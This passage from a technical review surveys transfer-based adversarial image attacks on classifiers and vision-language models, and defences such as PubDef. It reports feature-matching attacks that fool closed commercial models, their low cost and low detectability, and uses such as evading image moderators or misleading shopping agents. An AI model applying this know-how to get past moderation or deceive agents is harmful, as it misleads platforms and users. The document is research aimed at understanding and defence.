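| M-Attack-v2 | 7.0% | 37.9% | 38.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 6.0% | 44.5% | – |

Going from one surrogate to three raised the success rate at least fivefold. Adding two surrogates of other kinds changed almost nothing. The comparison is loose because the two groups selected their decoys separately and ran M-Attack-v2 with somewhat different settings. Still, the 67.2 percent that Jia and colleagues reached on GPT-5.4 seems to come from their better method of matching features, not from the larger set of surrogates.

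Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, found a similar jump with a different goal. They attacked models that shop for a user who has asked for the cheapest item. Each of their 200 screenshots showed an expensive product and a cheap one, and they altered only the expensive product's photo, with a budget of 8/255. Three closed models chose the expensive product 9 to 13 percent of the time when the attack used one open model as the surrogate. The rate rose to between 35 and 41 percent with two surrogates, compared with 2 percent when the photo was unaltered. The test favoured the attacker, who knew the page layout and needed the model to choose between only two products. The targets, such as GPT-4o, were also old by 2026.

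A single surrogate can be enough when the attacker computes one change that works on many pictures. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) did this with a CLIP model. The attacker describes the desired wrong answer in words, and the method searches for a pattern that moves CLIP's features in that direction whatever picture it is added to. Its best success rates were 84 percent on image search engines and 80 percent on closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The pattern has to work on many pictures, and under random rotation and resizing, so it can't rely on the details of any one picture. This may prevent overfitting much as extra surrogates do. These are best cases on models from 2024, so they don't contradict the low rates that Yuan and colleagues found with a single surrogate.

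Attacks made on CLIP can transfer to targets with other kinds of encoder. Yuan and colleagues tested six open models whose encoders come from three families, CLIP-style, AIMv2 and SigLIP. Their attacks used only CLIP surrogates and succeeded between 57.3 and 87.1 percent of the time on five of the six models. Those five must include at least one model with an AIMv2 or SigLIP encoder.

The attack succeeded against the sixth model, Google's Gemma 3, only 28.0 percent of the time, and even that figure probably overstates its success. Four old attacks that almost always failed on the other five models scored between 9 and 16 percent on Gemma 3, so some of its descriptions seem to have matched the decoy's for reasons unrelated to the attack. If Yuan and colleagues could say what makes Gemma 3 different, other developers might copy it, but one exception among six models isn't enough to identify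 the cause.

### Why wrong descriptions transfer and jailbreaks don't

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides the transfer of an encoder attack into two steps. The altered image must first change the features that the target's encoder computes. Those features must then pass through the connector and the language model and change the answer.

The image jailbreaks of Schaeffer and colleagues fail at the second step. When two models had the same encoder, the first step succeeded automatically, but the attack still didn't transfer. To produce a compliant answer, the image has to push a particular connector and language model into a state that ordinary pictures never produce. Developers don't train their models to react consistently to such images, so there is no reason to expect two models to react alike.

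The hard part of feature matching is fooling the target's encoder. Once the encoder represents the dog as a bus, the attack needs no weakness in the rest of the model, because the connector and the language model only have to describe the bus as they normally would. Every developer trains for that, and a better model does it more reliably. The shopping attack of Qian and Kang similarly relies on something the model already does, choosing a product, and gives it false evidence about which one to choose.

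Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on internal numbers rarely transfer between networks with different internal coordinates, which suggests why the second step is so hard for jailbreaks. The language model receives a picture as a set of internal numbers from the connector. A jailbreak image is built to produce harmful values of those numbers, but another connector will turn the same image into different values. Text avoids this problem because every language model receives the same words. On this account, feature matching transfers because it doesn't depend on the target's internal coordinates. It imitates a real picture, which the target's own connector can already translate.

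This explanation fits the failure between the one-stage and two-stage models, which trained their connectors differently, and the gradual loss of transfer as one model trained further. It fits less well when two models have the same language model, because both connectors must then produce numbers that the language model can use, so they can't differ by an arbitrary rotation. I conjecture that the connectors may agree on ordinary photographs but differ on the strange images that the jailbreak search produces. Running both kinds of attack on the same models would test this more directly, but neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues did so. The difference between their results can't come only from the age of the models, because Jia and colleagues fooled LLaVA 1.6, an open model from early 2024, 88.5 percent of the time.

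Zhang and colleagues investigated why some encoder attacks get through the first step but fail at the second. These attacks push a picture's features away from their original values without choosing a decoy. For each model, the researchers identified the fifth of the patches that mattered most. They then measured the overlap between models by dividing the number of shared patches by the number that either model selected. The overlap between a CLIP encoder and the complete model LLaVA was 0.112. Two random selections of a fifth would, on average, share 4 percent of the patches and together cover 36 percent, which gives 0.111. Knowing which patches matter to the encoder therefore did not help predict which ones the complete model would use.

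Patches chosen for their relevance to a written caption did better, with an overlap of 0.223. Zhang and colleagues also found that hiding these patches removed more content from the model's description than hiding the same number at random. VT-Attack, an existing attack, reached only 41 percent of the most relevant patches. An attack can thus disturb an encoder considerably and still leave the answer intact if the disturbance falls on the background. Matching the features of a whole decoy, patch group by patch group, makes this less likely, which is consistent with the large loss that Jia and colleagues measured when they left the patches out.

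By the same reasoning, feature matching can at best make the closed model respond as if the attacker had openly uploaded the decoy. This doesn't help someone who wants instructions for a weapon, because a picture of a weapon doesn't make the model more willing to give them. The attack is useful when someone else chooses or checks the pictures. For example, a merchant can make a shopping assistant misjudge a product that looks normal to customers, and a user can get a banned picture past an automatic moderator by matching its features to those of a landscape.

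### Shared encoders, retraining and the attacker's costs

Yuan and colleagues used feature matching to make 1,000 adversarial images in three hours on four Nvidia H200 processors, or about 43 seconds of processor time per image. At an assumed price of $4 an hour per processor, each image costs about five cents. None of the work is specific to one target, so the attacker can spread the cost over every service that accepts pictures. The images transfer because developers build on similar encoders or train their encoders on similar data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose their encoders, so outsiders can't tell which explains the results on their models.

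Failed attempts also carry little risk for the attacker. A failed jailbreak leaves a harmful request and a refusal in the owner's records, while a failed feature-matching attack leaves only a photograph of a dog and a correct description of it. The owner has little to notice, so the main drawback of a poor surrogate is that the attacker needs more attempts. At the rates Yuan and colleagues measured on GPT-5.4, an attacker needs about 17 attempts per success with one surrogate and about two attempts with three surrogates.

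The universal patterns of Xu, Dai and colleagues reduce the attacker's work further, because the attacker computes a pattern once and can then add it to any picture. Their method also reduced the number of queries by nearly 80 percent when used as the starting point for a query-based search.

Newer model versions have done little to stop feature matching. Jia and colleagues used the same 1,000 image pairs on older and newer models from each company.

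| Older model | Success | Newer model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 55.7–61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

Newer models from two of the three companies resisted the attack somewhat better. But Jia and colleagues had tuned the attack on the older models, so we would expect a small drop in success even if the newer ones were no more robust. Better attacks have changed success rates much more than new models have. On GPT-5.4, success rose from 21.9 percent with M-Attack, a 2025 method, to 67.2 percent with the October 2026 method, using the same surrogates and budget.

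Retraining protects much better against image jailbreaks. If someone steals a model's weights and makes an image that jailbreaks it, the image gradually stops working as the owner keeps training the model, and the attacker can't repair it without the new weights. But this takes a lot of training. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack faded almost completely only after the model had trained for three times as long. After 1.25 or 1.5 times as long, more of the effect remained, so a minor update might leave a stolen model useful as a surrogate.

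A company that fine-tunes a public vision-language model and keeps the result secret is easier to attack than one that trains its own. An attacker can download the same starting model and train several variants, which might be similar enough to the company's model to work as the eight surrogates did. The attacker would have to guess the training recipe, since images optimized on even eight closely related models failed against the two-stage model. A company could gain some protection from image jailbreaks by choosing an unusual recipe and keeping it secret. This wouldn't stop feature matching if the company kept the public encoder, because the attacker could compute an image's features exactly as the product does.

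## PubDef and other models trained to resist transfer

A company can train its secret model to resist attacks built using public models. Standard adversarial training also prepares a model for attacks that use its own weights, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the weights really are secret, the company may be able to do without that protection and avoid the loss of accuracy.

### Training on attacks against other models

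In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tried to fix a flaw in adversarial training with single-gradient-step attacks, a form that takes relatively little compute. Such training can cause gradient masking, where the model learns a loss that curves so sharply around each image that a single step doesn't produce an effective attack. An Inception v3 classifier trained this way misclassified 26.6 percent of ImageNet photographs when the attacker computed the step from the classifier's own weights, but 36.3 percent when the attacker used an undefended Inception v4.

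Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial examples computed on other, fixed models to the training data. The model in training can't weaken those attacks, so it has to learn to resist them. The table shows the results for a larger classifier, Inception ResNet v2, when the attack can change each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 256. The test used different surrogates from those used in training.

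| Training | Errors on ordinary photographs | Errors under the worst of 20 transfer attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| adversarial (one step) | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The model remained vulnerable to stronger white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a model which resists the attacks used in training has limited error on a future transfer attack, as long as that attack isn't "much stronger" than those on average. In 2017 this condition seemed fairly likely to hold. Attacks that take many small steps do the most damage when the attacker has the target's weights, but they transferred poorly.

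Attackers have since learned to make such attacks transfer. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports success rates of 96.2, 93.3 and 89.7 percent against three models trained with ensemble adversarial training. The test conditions may differ from those of 2017, but the success rates are so much higher that little of the original protection can remain.

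A 2017 competition had already shown how far a defence's accuracy can drop under the strongest attack. The attackers submitted altered images without querying the defences. The model from Tramèr and colleagues came first of 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3 percent accuracy, and they then published it. The eventual winner, a different defence, also averaged 95.3 percent, but its accuracy fell to 11.8 percent against some attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6 percent, combined the published model with random changes to each image. Some of the attacks it faced used the published weights.

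### Ensembles whose members fail differently

An owner can also run several models and combine their answers. If the models have different weaknesses and an attack fools one, the others will outvote it. No single model has to be robust, so each can keep using the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described, and the ensemble should stay accurate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained ensembles to have this property. Suppose one training photograph shows a dog and another a ship. The method changes the ship slightly until a hidden layer of one member responds to it as it does to the dog. A person still sees a ship, so the change reveals which fragile features that member uses to recognise dogs. The other members then learn to call the altered picture a ship. If $x'_j$ is a picture altered to fool member $j$ and $y_s$ is the label a person would give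 it, member $i$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i} L\big(f_i(x'_j),\, y_s\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss. The members take turns, so each is pushed away from the current weaknesses of the others. In an ensemble of three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 3 to 6 percent of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70 percent for an earlier method.

*TRS* (2021) instead adds a penalty for each pair of members that grows with the cosine between their gradients and with the length of the gradients. In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, these two quantities determine the damage from a transfer attack.

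But the attacker's surrogate is not a member of the ensemble, so it may share a different weakness with each of several members, and a single change to the image can exploit them all. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of ensemble, DVERGE and TRS, on CIFAR-10 against attacks from 24 public models. The best attack reduced DVERGE's accuracy to 33.4 percent and TRS's to 30.1 percent. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 59.6 and 66.7 percent, still below the 68.8 percent of the best single adversarially trained model.

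The PubDef paper also adapts TRS to the secrecy problem by holding the public models fixed and pushing one model's gradients away from theirs. This model's accuracy under attack was 49.9 percent. Training a model to differ from public models therefore helped less than training it to classify their adversarial examples correctly, as PubDef does.

### What PubDef leaves to secrecy and monitoring

PubDef assumes an attacker who has every public model trained for the same task but can't train or fine-tune one. The attacker may lack suitable data, or the training may cost more than the attack is worth. The attacker can submit finished adversarial examples to the target but can't use repeated queries to search for one. This limit on queries is realistic if a single failure exposes the attacker, as it may in a face check, or if the owner has another defence that works against queries.

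Sitawarin and colleagues compare the combined defenses to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an attack succeeds only if it passes through a hole in each. Keeping the weights secret stops white-box attacks, and stateful detection or added randomness is meant to stop attacks that use many queries. Neither stops an attacker who makes an adversarial image on a public model and needs only one query. PubDef is designed to defend against that attack.

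This narrower problem is much easier because the attacker can choose only a public model and an attack method, whereas a white-box attacker can choose any change within the budget. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice as a game and begin with a small version that has four public models and one method. If the owner trains four models, each against attacks from one of the public models, and picks among them at random in the best proportions, accuracy is 73.0 percent against the attacker's best strategy. Each specialised model does poorly against attacks from the other public models. A single model trained against all four does better, with 90.4 to 96.3 percent accuracy depending on which public model the attacker uses.

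PubDef therefore trains one model with weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y\big)\Big],$$

where $x_i$ is the input $x$ altered by the $i$-th combination of surrogate and method, and $\pi_i$ is the weight that combination gets. On CIFAR-10, simply picking one combination at random for each training step worked about as well as anything more elaborate. On ImageNet, giving more weight to the attacks that currently did most harm raised accuracy under attack from 58.6 to 63.0 percent.

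The altered inputs don't depend on $\theta$, so the owner can compute them once before training starts. With 50 passes through the data, PubDef takes about half as much computation as adversarial training.

### One surrogate from each group

Training against four well-chosen public models is enough, so the owner doesn't have to use them all. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the way a surrogate was trained mattered most, and sorted public models into four groups accordingly. One group contains ordinary models. Two contain adversarially trained models, one with a limit on the change to each colour value and the other with a limit on the overall (Euclidean) length of the change. The fourth contains models trained to withstand accidental damage to images, such as noise and blur. PubDef uses one model from each group, except for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where it uses only three models because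 public models trained with a limit on overall length were hard to find.

The researchers then left out one group at a time on CIFAR-10.

| Group left out of training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| none | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| ordinary models | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| adversarially trained, limit on each value | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| adversarially trained, limit on overall length | 95.0% | 60.1% |
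| trained to withstand noise and blur | 94.9% | 56.9% |

The best attack always came from the group that was left out. Omitting the models that withstand noise and blur led to a loss of 31.7 points, although part of that loss came from having only three surrogates. The loss was much smaller when a second model from another group took the empty place.

Training on all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about as much. Choosing the four surrogates at random, without regard to group, gave an average accuracy under attack of 62.9 percent, which is worse than adversarial training. An owner who overlooks a whole type of public model could therefore lose most of the benefit without noticing, because ordinary accuracy hardly changes.

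### The test against 264 attacks

For each of the three image datasets, Sitawarin and colleagues chose 24 public models and 11 attack methods, giving 264 combinations. They assumed that the attacker knows about the defence and picks the most damaging combination.

| Model | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked |
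|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef was as accurate under the strongest transfer attack as the adversarially trained model was with no attack. These figures include photographs that the model would have misclassified without an attack. Among the photographs that PubDef normally classifies correctly, the strongest attack caused errors on about 8 percent in CIFAR-10, 33 percent in CIFAR-100 and 20 percent in ImageNet. The strongest attack on ImageNet used a public ResNet-50, which has the same architecture as the PubDef model.

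These figures are for the one combination that did the most damage over the whole test set. An attacker who could try several would do better, because different combinations may fool different photographs. Yang and colleagues scored DVERGE more strictly, counting an image as correctly classified only if the model withstood all 30 altered versions of it.

The choice of attack methods can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) warns that input diversity, a common step that randomly resizes the image while the attack is being computed, can make attacks from robust surrogates look weaker than they are. PubDef's test partly avoids this error because it includes several methods without that step. One of them, plain projected gradient descent, did better than most of the sophisticated methods.

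Combining surrogates, which had made attacks on commercial models far more successful, didn't help against PubDef. Attacks on groups of four public models left it with 91.7 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they did less damage than attacks on the best single surrogate. However, Sitawarin and colleagues combined the models in a simple way and left more advanced methods to later work. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer would probably have more trouble than one who accepts any wrong answer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that compares many attacks, found that all the targeted ones had limited success against defended models.

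### Why unseen attacks mostly fail

PubDef trains on only three or four of the 264 combinations. Its accuracy was only slightly lower against the most effective of all 264 than against those it trained on, falling from 90.3 to 88.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6 to 50.8 percent on CIFAR-100. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 70.6 to 63.0 percent.

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferable attacks on a given image occupy only a small part of the space the perturbation budget allows, and that a few examples are therefore enough to cover it. Attacks made on adversarially trained models do resemble each other. In each group of 44 attacks, made with 11 methods on four surrogates, the directions have an average cosine of about 0.23. On three CIFAR-10 images, about 15 dimensions accounted for 90 percent of the variation among the attacks, though 44 attacks could not span more than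 44 dimensions. Earlier experiments on MNIST had similarly found about 25 directions that fooled two networks at once.

The explanation fits ordinary surrogates less well, because PubDef resists most attacks made on them even though those attacks have an average cosine of only 0.04. Some of this resistance seems to come from training against the other groups. A model trained only against a surrogate that withstands noise and blur kept over 80 percent accuracy against attacks from ordinary surrogates. Training against some other groups did not help in this way, and nobody has explained the difference.

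The surrogates and the target were also trained on the same standard image datasets, which may make unseen attacks resemble the training attacks more than they would in practice. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tested a related defence on models that detect faked images. Training on attacks from several surrogates helped most when attacker and defender used the same data but different architectures. The benefit shrank when their data differed.

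Once a robust model is public, attackers can use it as a surrogate, but a PubDef owner can also train against it. The surrogates most dangerous to PubDef were adversarially trained models, especially on CIFAR-100. *Defense That Attacks*, which compared 36 models, proposes that developers measure how well attacks built on a robust model transfer to other models, as well as how well the model itself resists attack.

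### Attackers who break the assumptions

A white-box attack with enough steps reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0 percent, so the defense gives no protection if the model's weights leak. A company that ships its model to customers' machines, as Cylance did, therefore can't rely on PubDef. After a leak, the owner could train a new model and treat the old one as another public surrogate, but how well the new model would resist attacks built on the old one is an open question.

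Query-based attacks are a more immediate problem. Sitawarin and colleagues ran one on CIFAR-10, the Square Attack, which uses the target's scores. They also tried an existing defence against such attacks, adding random noise to every input.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| best adversarially trained | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
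| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| best adversarially trained, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

Noise made PubDef the more robust of the two models but cut its advantage in ordinary accuracy from 10.8 points to 3.9. The owner could keep the full accuracy by relying on stateful detection instead, but Feng and colleagues have shown how to evade the best-known detectors. Sitawarin and colleagues list better defences against sophisticated query attacks as future work.

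PubDef's designers acknowledge that an attacker who trains a private surrogate may also get past it. They suggest that the attacker could collect a training set and either pay people to label it or have the target model label it. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) found that information about the training data seems critical to an attack's success, because attackers use it to train surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack came within 7.3 percentage points of the best white-box attack.

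PubDef's code is public, so this attacker could train their own PubDef model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives some reason to expect that attacks made on that model would transfer. It studied defences that clean an image before classification or use a robust vision encoder, and found that attacks transferred strongly between defended systems whose robust parts reacted alike. Attacks transferred weakly when the attacker used an ordinary encoder or a weaker cleaning method as the surrogate. However, Tramèr and colleagues found that one of their defended models resisted attacks made on another that they had trained in nearly the same way.

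PubDef also covers only attacks that change each colour value by no more than a set limit. It has not been tested against an attacker who rotates a picture, crops it or covers part of it with a sticker.

No later paper seems to have attacked PubDef by name. That is only weak evidence in its favour, since researchers tend to attack widely used defences.

### Diversity from separate training

Newer work has returned to diversity, and some of it suggests that an owner can get diversity without a special training objective. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame tested this in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks* (2025) by dividing CIFAR-10 among three, five or seven learners, which shared no training images. Each learner tuned its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in each training step. The system averaged the learners'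 answers.

They attacked the system with a method that Sitawarin and colleagues had not tested, which combines several surrogates and looks for weaknesses they share. Ordinary ensembles had an average robustness of 31 to 37 percent against this attack and two variants of it, compared with 66 to 73 percent for systems whose learners also differed in architecture and training method. Adding learners increased robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered images, because each learner had fewer images to learn from. With seven learners, that accuracy was 82 percent, compared with 94 percent for an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

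Andreina and colleagues attribute a gain of 34.5 points to separate tuning and find no significant effect from different architectures or optimisers. If they are right, a company could gain protection just by tuning its training privately. But the comparison doesn't isolate the tuning, because members of the ordinary ensembles trained on all the images with public code, while each separately tuned learner had only a fraction of them. The smaller training sets may account for some of the gain. On Fashion-MNIST, where even ordinary ensembles were about 94 percent robust, separate tuning made no significant difference.

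Their robustness figures also can't be compared with PubDef's. In their figures, an attack counts as a success if it changes the model's answer, so a picture that the model gets wrong both before and after the attack counts as robust. One of their systems scored 80 percent against one attack, although its ordinary accuracy was 79 percent.

Other results support the idea that dissimilar models share fewer weaknesses. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studied sets of models that perform almost equally well on a task. The researchers attacked the best model, then searched the set for the one that did best on the altered data. The stronger the attack, the less the chosen model resembled the attacked one. An owner could use the same search to pick a secret model that differs from public ones, if the task allows several good solutions.

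Diversity can also come from filters placed in front of the model. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several filters to have different gradients, and attacks built on one filter mostly failed on the others. That test used a budget of only 4/255 and measured transfer between the filters, not from an outside surrogate, so DRIFT could still have the weakness found in DVERGE. *MAPE* (2026) trains a separate network to remove adversarial changes, using attacks on two substitute models. The owner can then put this network in front of other classifiers without retraining it. It outperformed two older defences of the same kind on both new classifiers tested.

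### Secure, or only costly to attack

PubDef makes a model harder to attack, but not secure. How much harder depends on how the owner responds to failed attempts. On ImageNet, the best public attack works on about one in five of the photographs that PubDef normally classifies correctly. Under the earlier model of account closures, which treats attempts as independent, an attacker with one account succeeds 71 percent of the time if each failure has a 10 percent chance of closing the account, and 20 percent of the time if every failure closes it. The best attack fooled the undefended model every time, so monitoring would have had no failures to detect. PubDef causes failures that monitoring can detect, so in this respect the two defenses strengthen each other.

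However, some attacks can get past several defenses at once. An attacker can train a private surrogate with varied queries, which a detector of near-copies can miss, and PubDef trained only against public models, not that surrogate. The 6,400 queries that Papernot and colleagues used to attack a digit classifier would cost less than $10 at typical prices, but a task like ImageNet would take many more queries and a lot of computing.

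PubDef suits an owner who faces many attackers with little skill or money, such as a platform that filters spam images. Most of these attackers will use whatever public model is available, and the defence lowers ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by only about two points. It is much less suitable for a border agency, because the agency's attackers may be able to pay for a private surrogate.

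## Hiding whether a model is defended

Announcing that a model has been trained to resist adversarial examples may reassure customers, but it could also help attackers choose which kind of surrogate to use. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much attackers gain from knowing this when they know nothing else about the model or its defence.

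### Surrogates that match the target

They tested nine attack methods on 181 public image classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist adversarial examples. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the rest as targets. For each dataset, the surrogates included several undefended models and the least robust, the middle and the most robust defended models in the ranking. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the targets' error rates, averaged over the nine methods. The ranges cover the three defended surrogates.

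| Targets | Errors without an attack | Added by undefended surrogates | Added by defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98% | 71.43 | 14.72–22.23 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28% | 2.54 | 7.15–9.00 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22% | 33.21 | 5.36–8.16 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34% | 1.70 | 3.41–4.38 |

In every row, attackers did best when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. Matching mattered much more against undefended targets, where the wrong kind of surrogate weakened attacks by at least 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. Against defended targets, it weakened them by about 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 3 on ImageNet, because even attacks from a matching surrogate did little damage.

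The averages for defended targets include two methods that barely damaged them with any surrogate, and a real attacker would choose a better method. With VNI-FGSM, a many-step relative of the fast gradient sign method, switching to the middle defended surrogate increased the damage to defended targets from 3.40 to 17.19 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 1.67 to 8.07 on ImageNet. The paper also gives ratios, but percentage points are easier to interpret because some of the ratios divide one rise by the other, while others divide the difference between the rises by the smaller one.

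*RobustBlack* found the same pattern on ImageNet with the same budget. Attacks made on ordinary surrogates succeeded 35.19 percentage points more often than attacks made on robust ones when the target was undefended, but 6.42 points less often when the targets were robust.

Knowing how robust the target is would probably give an attacker little extra help. Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates and found no consistent relationship between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks on other defended models. An attacker may not even need separate surrogates for defended and undefended targets. One method, LGV, keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, which probably destroys much of its robustness. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV still raised the error rate of undefended targets by 89.50 percentage points.

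### The game between owner and attacker

To put a value on secrecy, Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice as a game, as PubDef's designers did. The owner decides whether to use a defended model, and the attacker decides whether to use a defended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the target's error rate under attack, which the owner wants to keep low. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the payoffs are:

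| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Neither side has a choice that is always best. If the attacker always uses a defended surrogate, the owner does slightly better with an undefended model. But if the owner always uses an undefended model, the attacker can switch to an undefended surrogate and succeed far more often. The owner therefore does best by choosing at random between the two.

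Let $q$ be the probability that the owner uses the undefended model. The attacker's expected payoff is $58.16q + 30.01(1-q)$ with an undefended surrogate and $34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$ with a defended one. The owner wants to make the larger of the two as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q),$$

$$q = \frac{6.40}{29.72} \approx 0.215.$$

If the defender uses an undefended model 21.5 percent of the time, the error rate is 36.07 percent whichever surrogate the attacker picks. By the same calculation, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.3 percent of the time. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

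Now suppose the owner has to announce the choice first. The attacker will match it, so the error rate will be 58.16 percent for an undefended model and 36.41 percent for a defended one. The owner chooses the defended model, and the error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than with the secret mix.

Under the same attack on CIFAR-10, a defended model has a lower error rate than an undefended one against both kinds of surrogate. The owner would therefore always use a defended model and would lose nothing by announcing it.

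Disclosing whether the model was defended hurt its owner in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When Fenaux and colleagues also let the attacker choose among the nine attacks, the owner lost 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

Defending a model protects it much more than hiding whether it is defended. Against an attacker who knows the model's status and uses the best of the nine methods, defence lowers the error rate from 71.09 to 36.41 percent on ImageNet and from 98.43 to 29.47 percent on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet reduction is almost 35 percentage points, and secrecy adds another 0.18.

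These figures assume that every input is an attack. The defended ImageNet models also have an error rate about 4 percentage points higher on ordinary photographs. If fewer than about 11 percent of inputs are attacks, the undefended models make fewer errors overall, even when the attacker knows they are undefended. An owner may still prefer the defended model, because one successful attack can do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

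### Where the benefit of secrecy comes from

The 0.34 points don't show that openness itself is harmful, because Fenaux and colleagues allow the open owner to commit only to one model or the other. If the owner instead published the 21.5 percent and drew a model at random for each input, the error rate would still be 36.07 percent, because that figure was already calculated for an attacker who knows the odds. Only the result of each draw has to stay secret, and Kerckhoffs's principle allows such a secret because it is replaced with every input.

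If the owner draws a model at random for each query, an attacker who can submit the same image ten times will reach the undefended model at least once with probability $1 - 0.785^{10}$, or about 91 percent. The owner could instead draw once and keep that model in service, but then the attacker can test which model it is. On CIFAR-10, LGV examples made on an undefended surrogate fool undefended targets 98 percent of the time and defended ones 15 percent, so one query with such an image would usually reveal whether the model is defended.

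Much of the measured benefit also comes from undefended models being more accurate when they are not attacked. When the attacker used a defended surrogate, the undefended ImageNet models had an error rate of 34.84 percent and the defended ones 36.41 percent. But the attack added 10.62 points to the error rate of the undefended models, which had started lower, and only 8.07 points to that of the defended models. If the game counted only the errors that the attack adds, the owner would always choose the defended model, and announcing it would do no harm. Counted this way, the harm from disclosure disappears in seven of the 11 cases.

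Secrecy could help an owner more if their model is hard to tell apart from many undefended ones. The same equation implies that an attacker should use an undefended surrogate if more than 21.5 percent of the models they might face are undefended. A defended model then has an error rate of 30.01 percent instead of 36.41, so secrecy lowers it by 6.40 points. On CIFAR-10, using an undefended surrogate against a defended model lowers the error rate by 13.79 points.

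The benefit of hiding whether a model is defended may be realistic, because many owners don't defend their models and most tests of transfer attacks have used only undefended surrogates. But it depends on the attacker having only one attempt, because with two they can submit one image made on a defended surrogate and another made on an undefended one.

Fenaux and colleagues measured only how much attackers gain from knowing whether a model is defended, and only for untargeted attacks on image classifiers. They didn't test the effect of knowing the model's architecture, training data or method of defence, which could help attackers much more. Papernot and colleagues, for example, could have learned from Amazon's documentation which type of substitute to train.

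### Slightly robust surrogates and targeted attacks

A public robust model can help attackers even if the secret target is undefended. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) showed this for targeted attacks, which usually transfer poorly from a single surrogate. Its surrogates were versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had already released, some of them adversarially trained to resist changes up to a certain Euclidean length. A length of 0.1 is tiny, since changing every value of an ordinary ImageNet input by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.

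They chose a random wrong label for each of 1,000 photographs and allowed perturbations of up to 16/255. The table shows how often the target gave the chosen label when the attack used the best of their three loss functions for ordinary surrogates.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained to resist length 0.1 | Trained to resist length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
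| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Liu and colleagues needed four surrogates to raise targeted success above a few percent. Better optimisation accounts for some of the improvement since then, because even the ordinary surrogate did well on DenseNet-121. But on the two transformer targets, ViT and CLIP, an ordinary surrogate almost always failed, and a slightly robust one made attacks practical.

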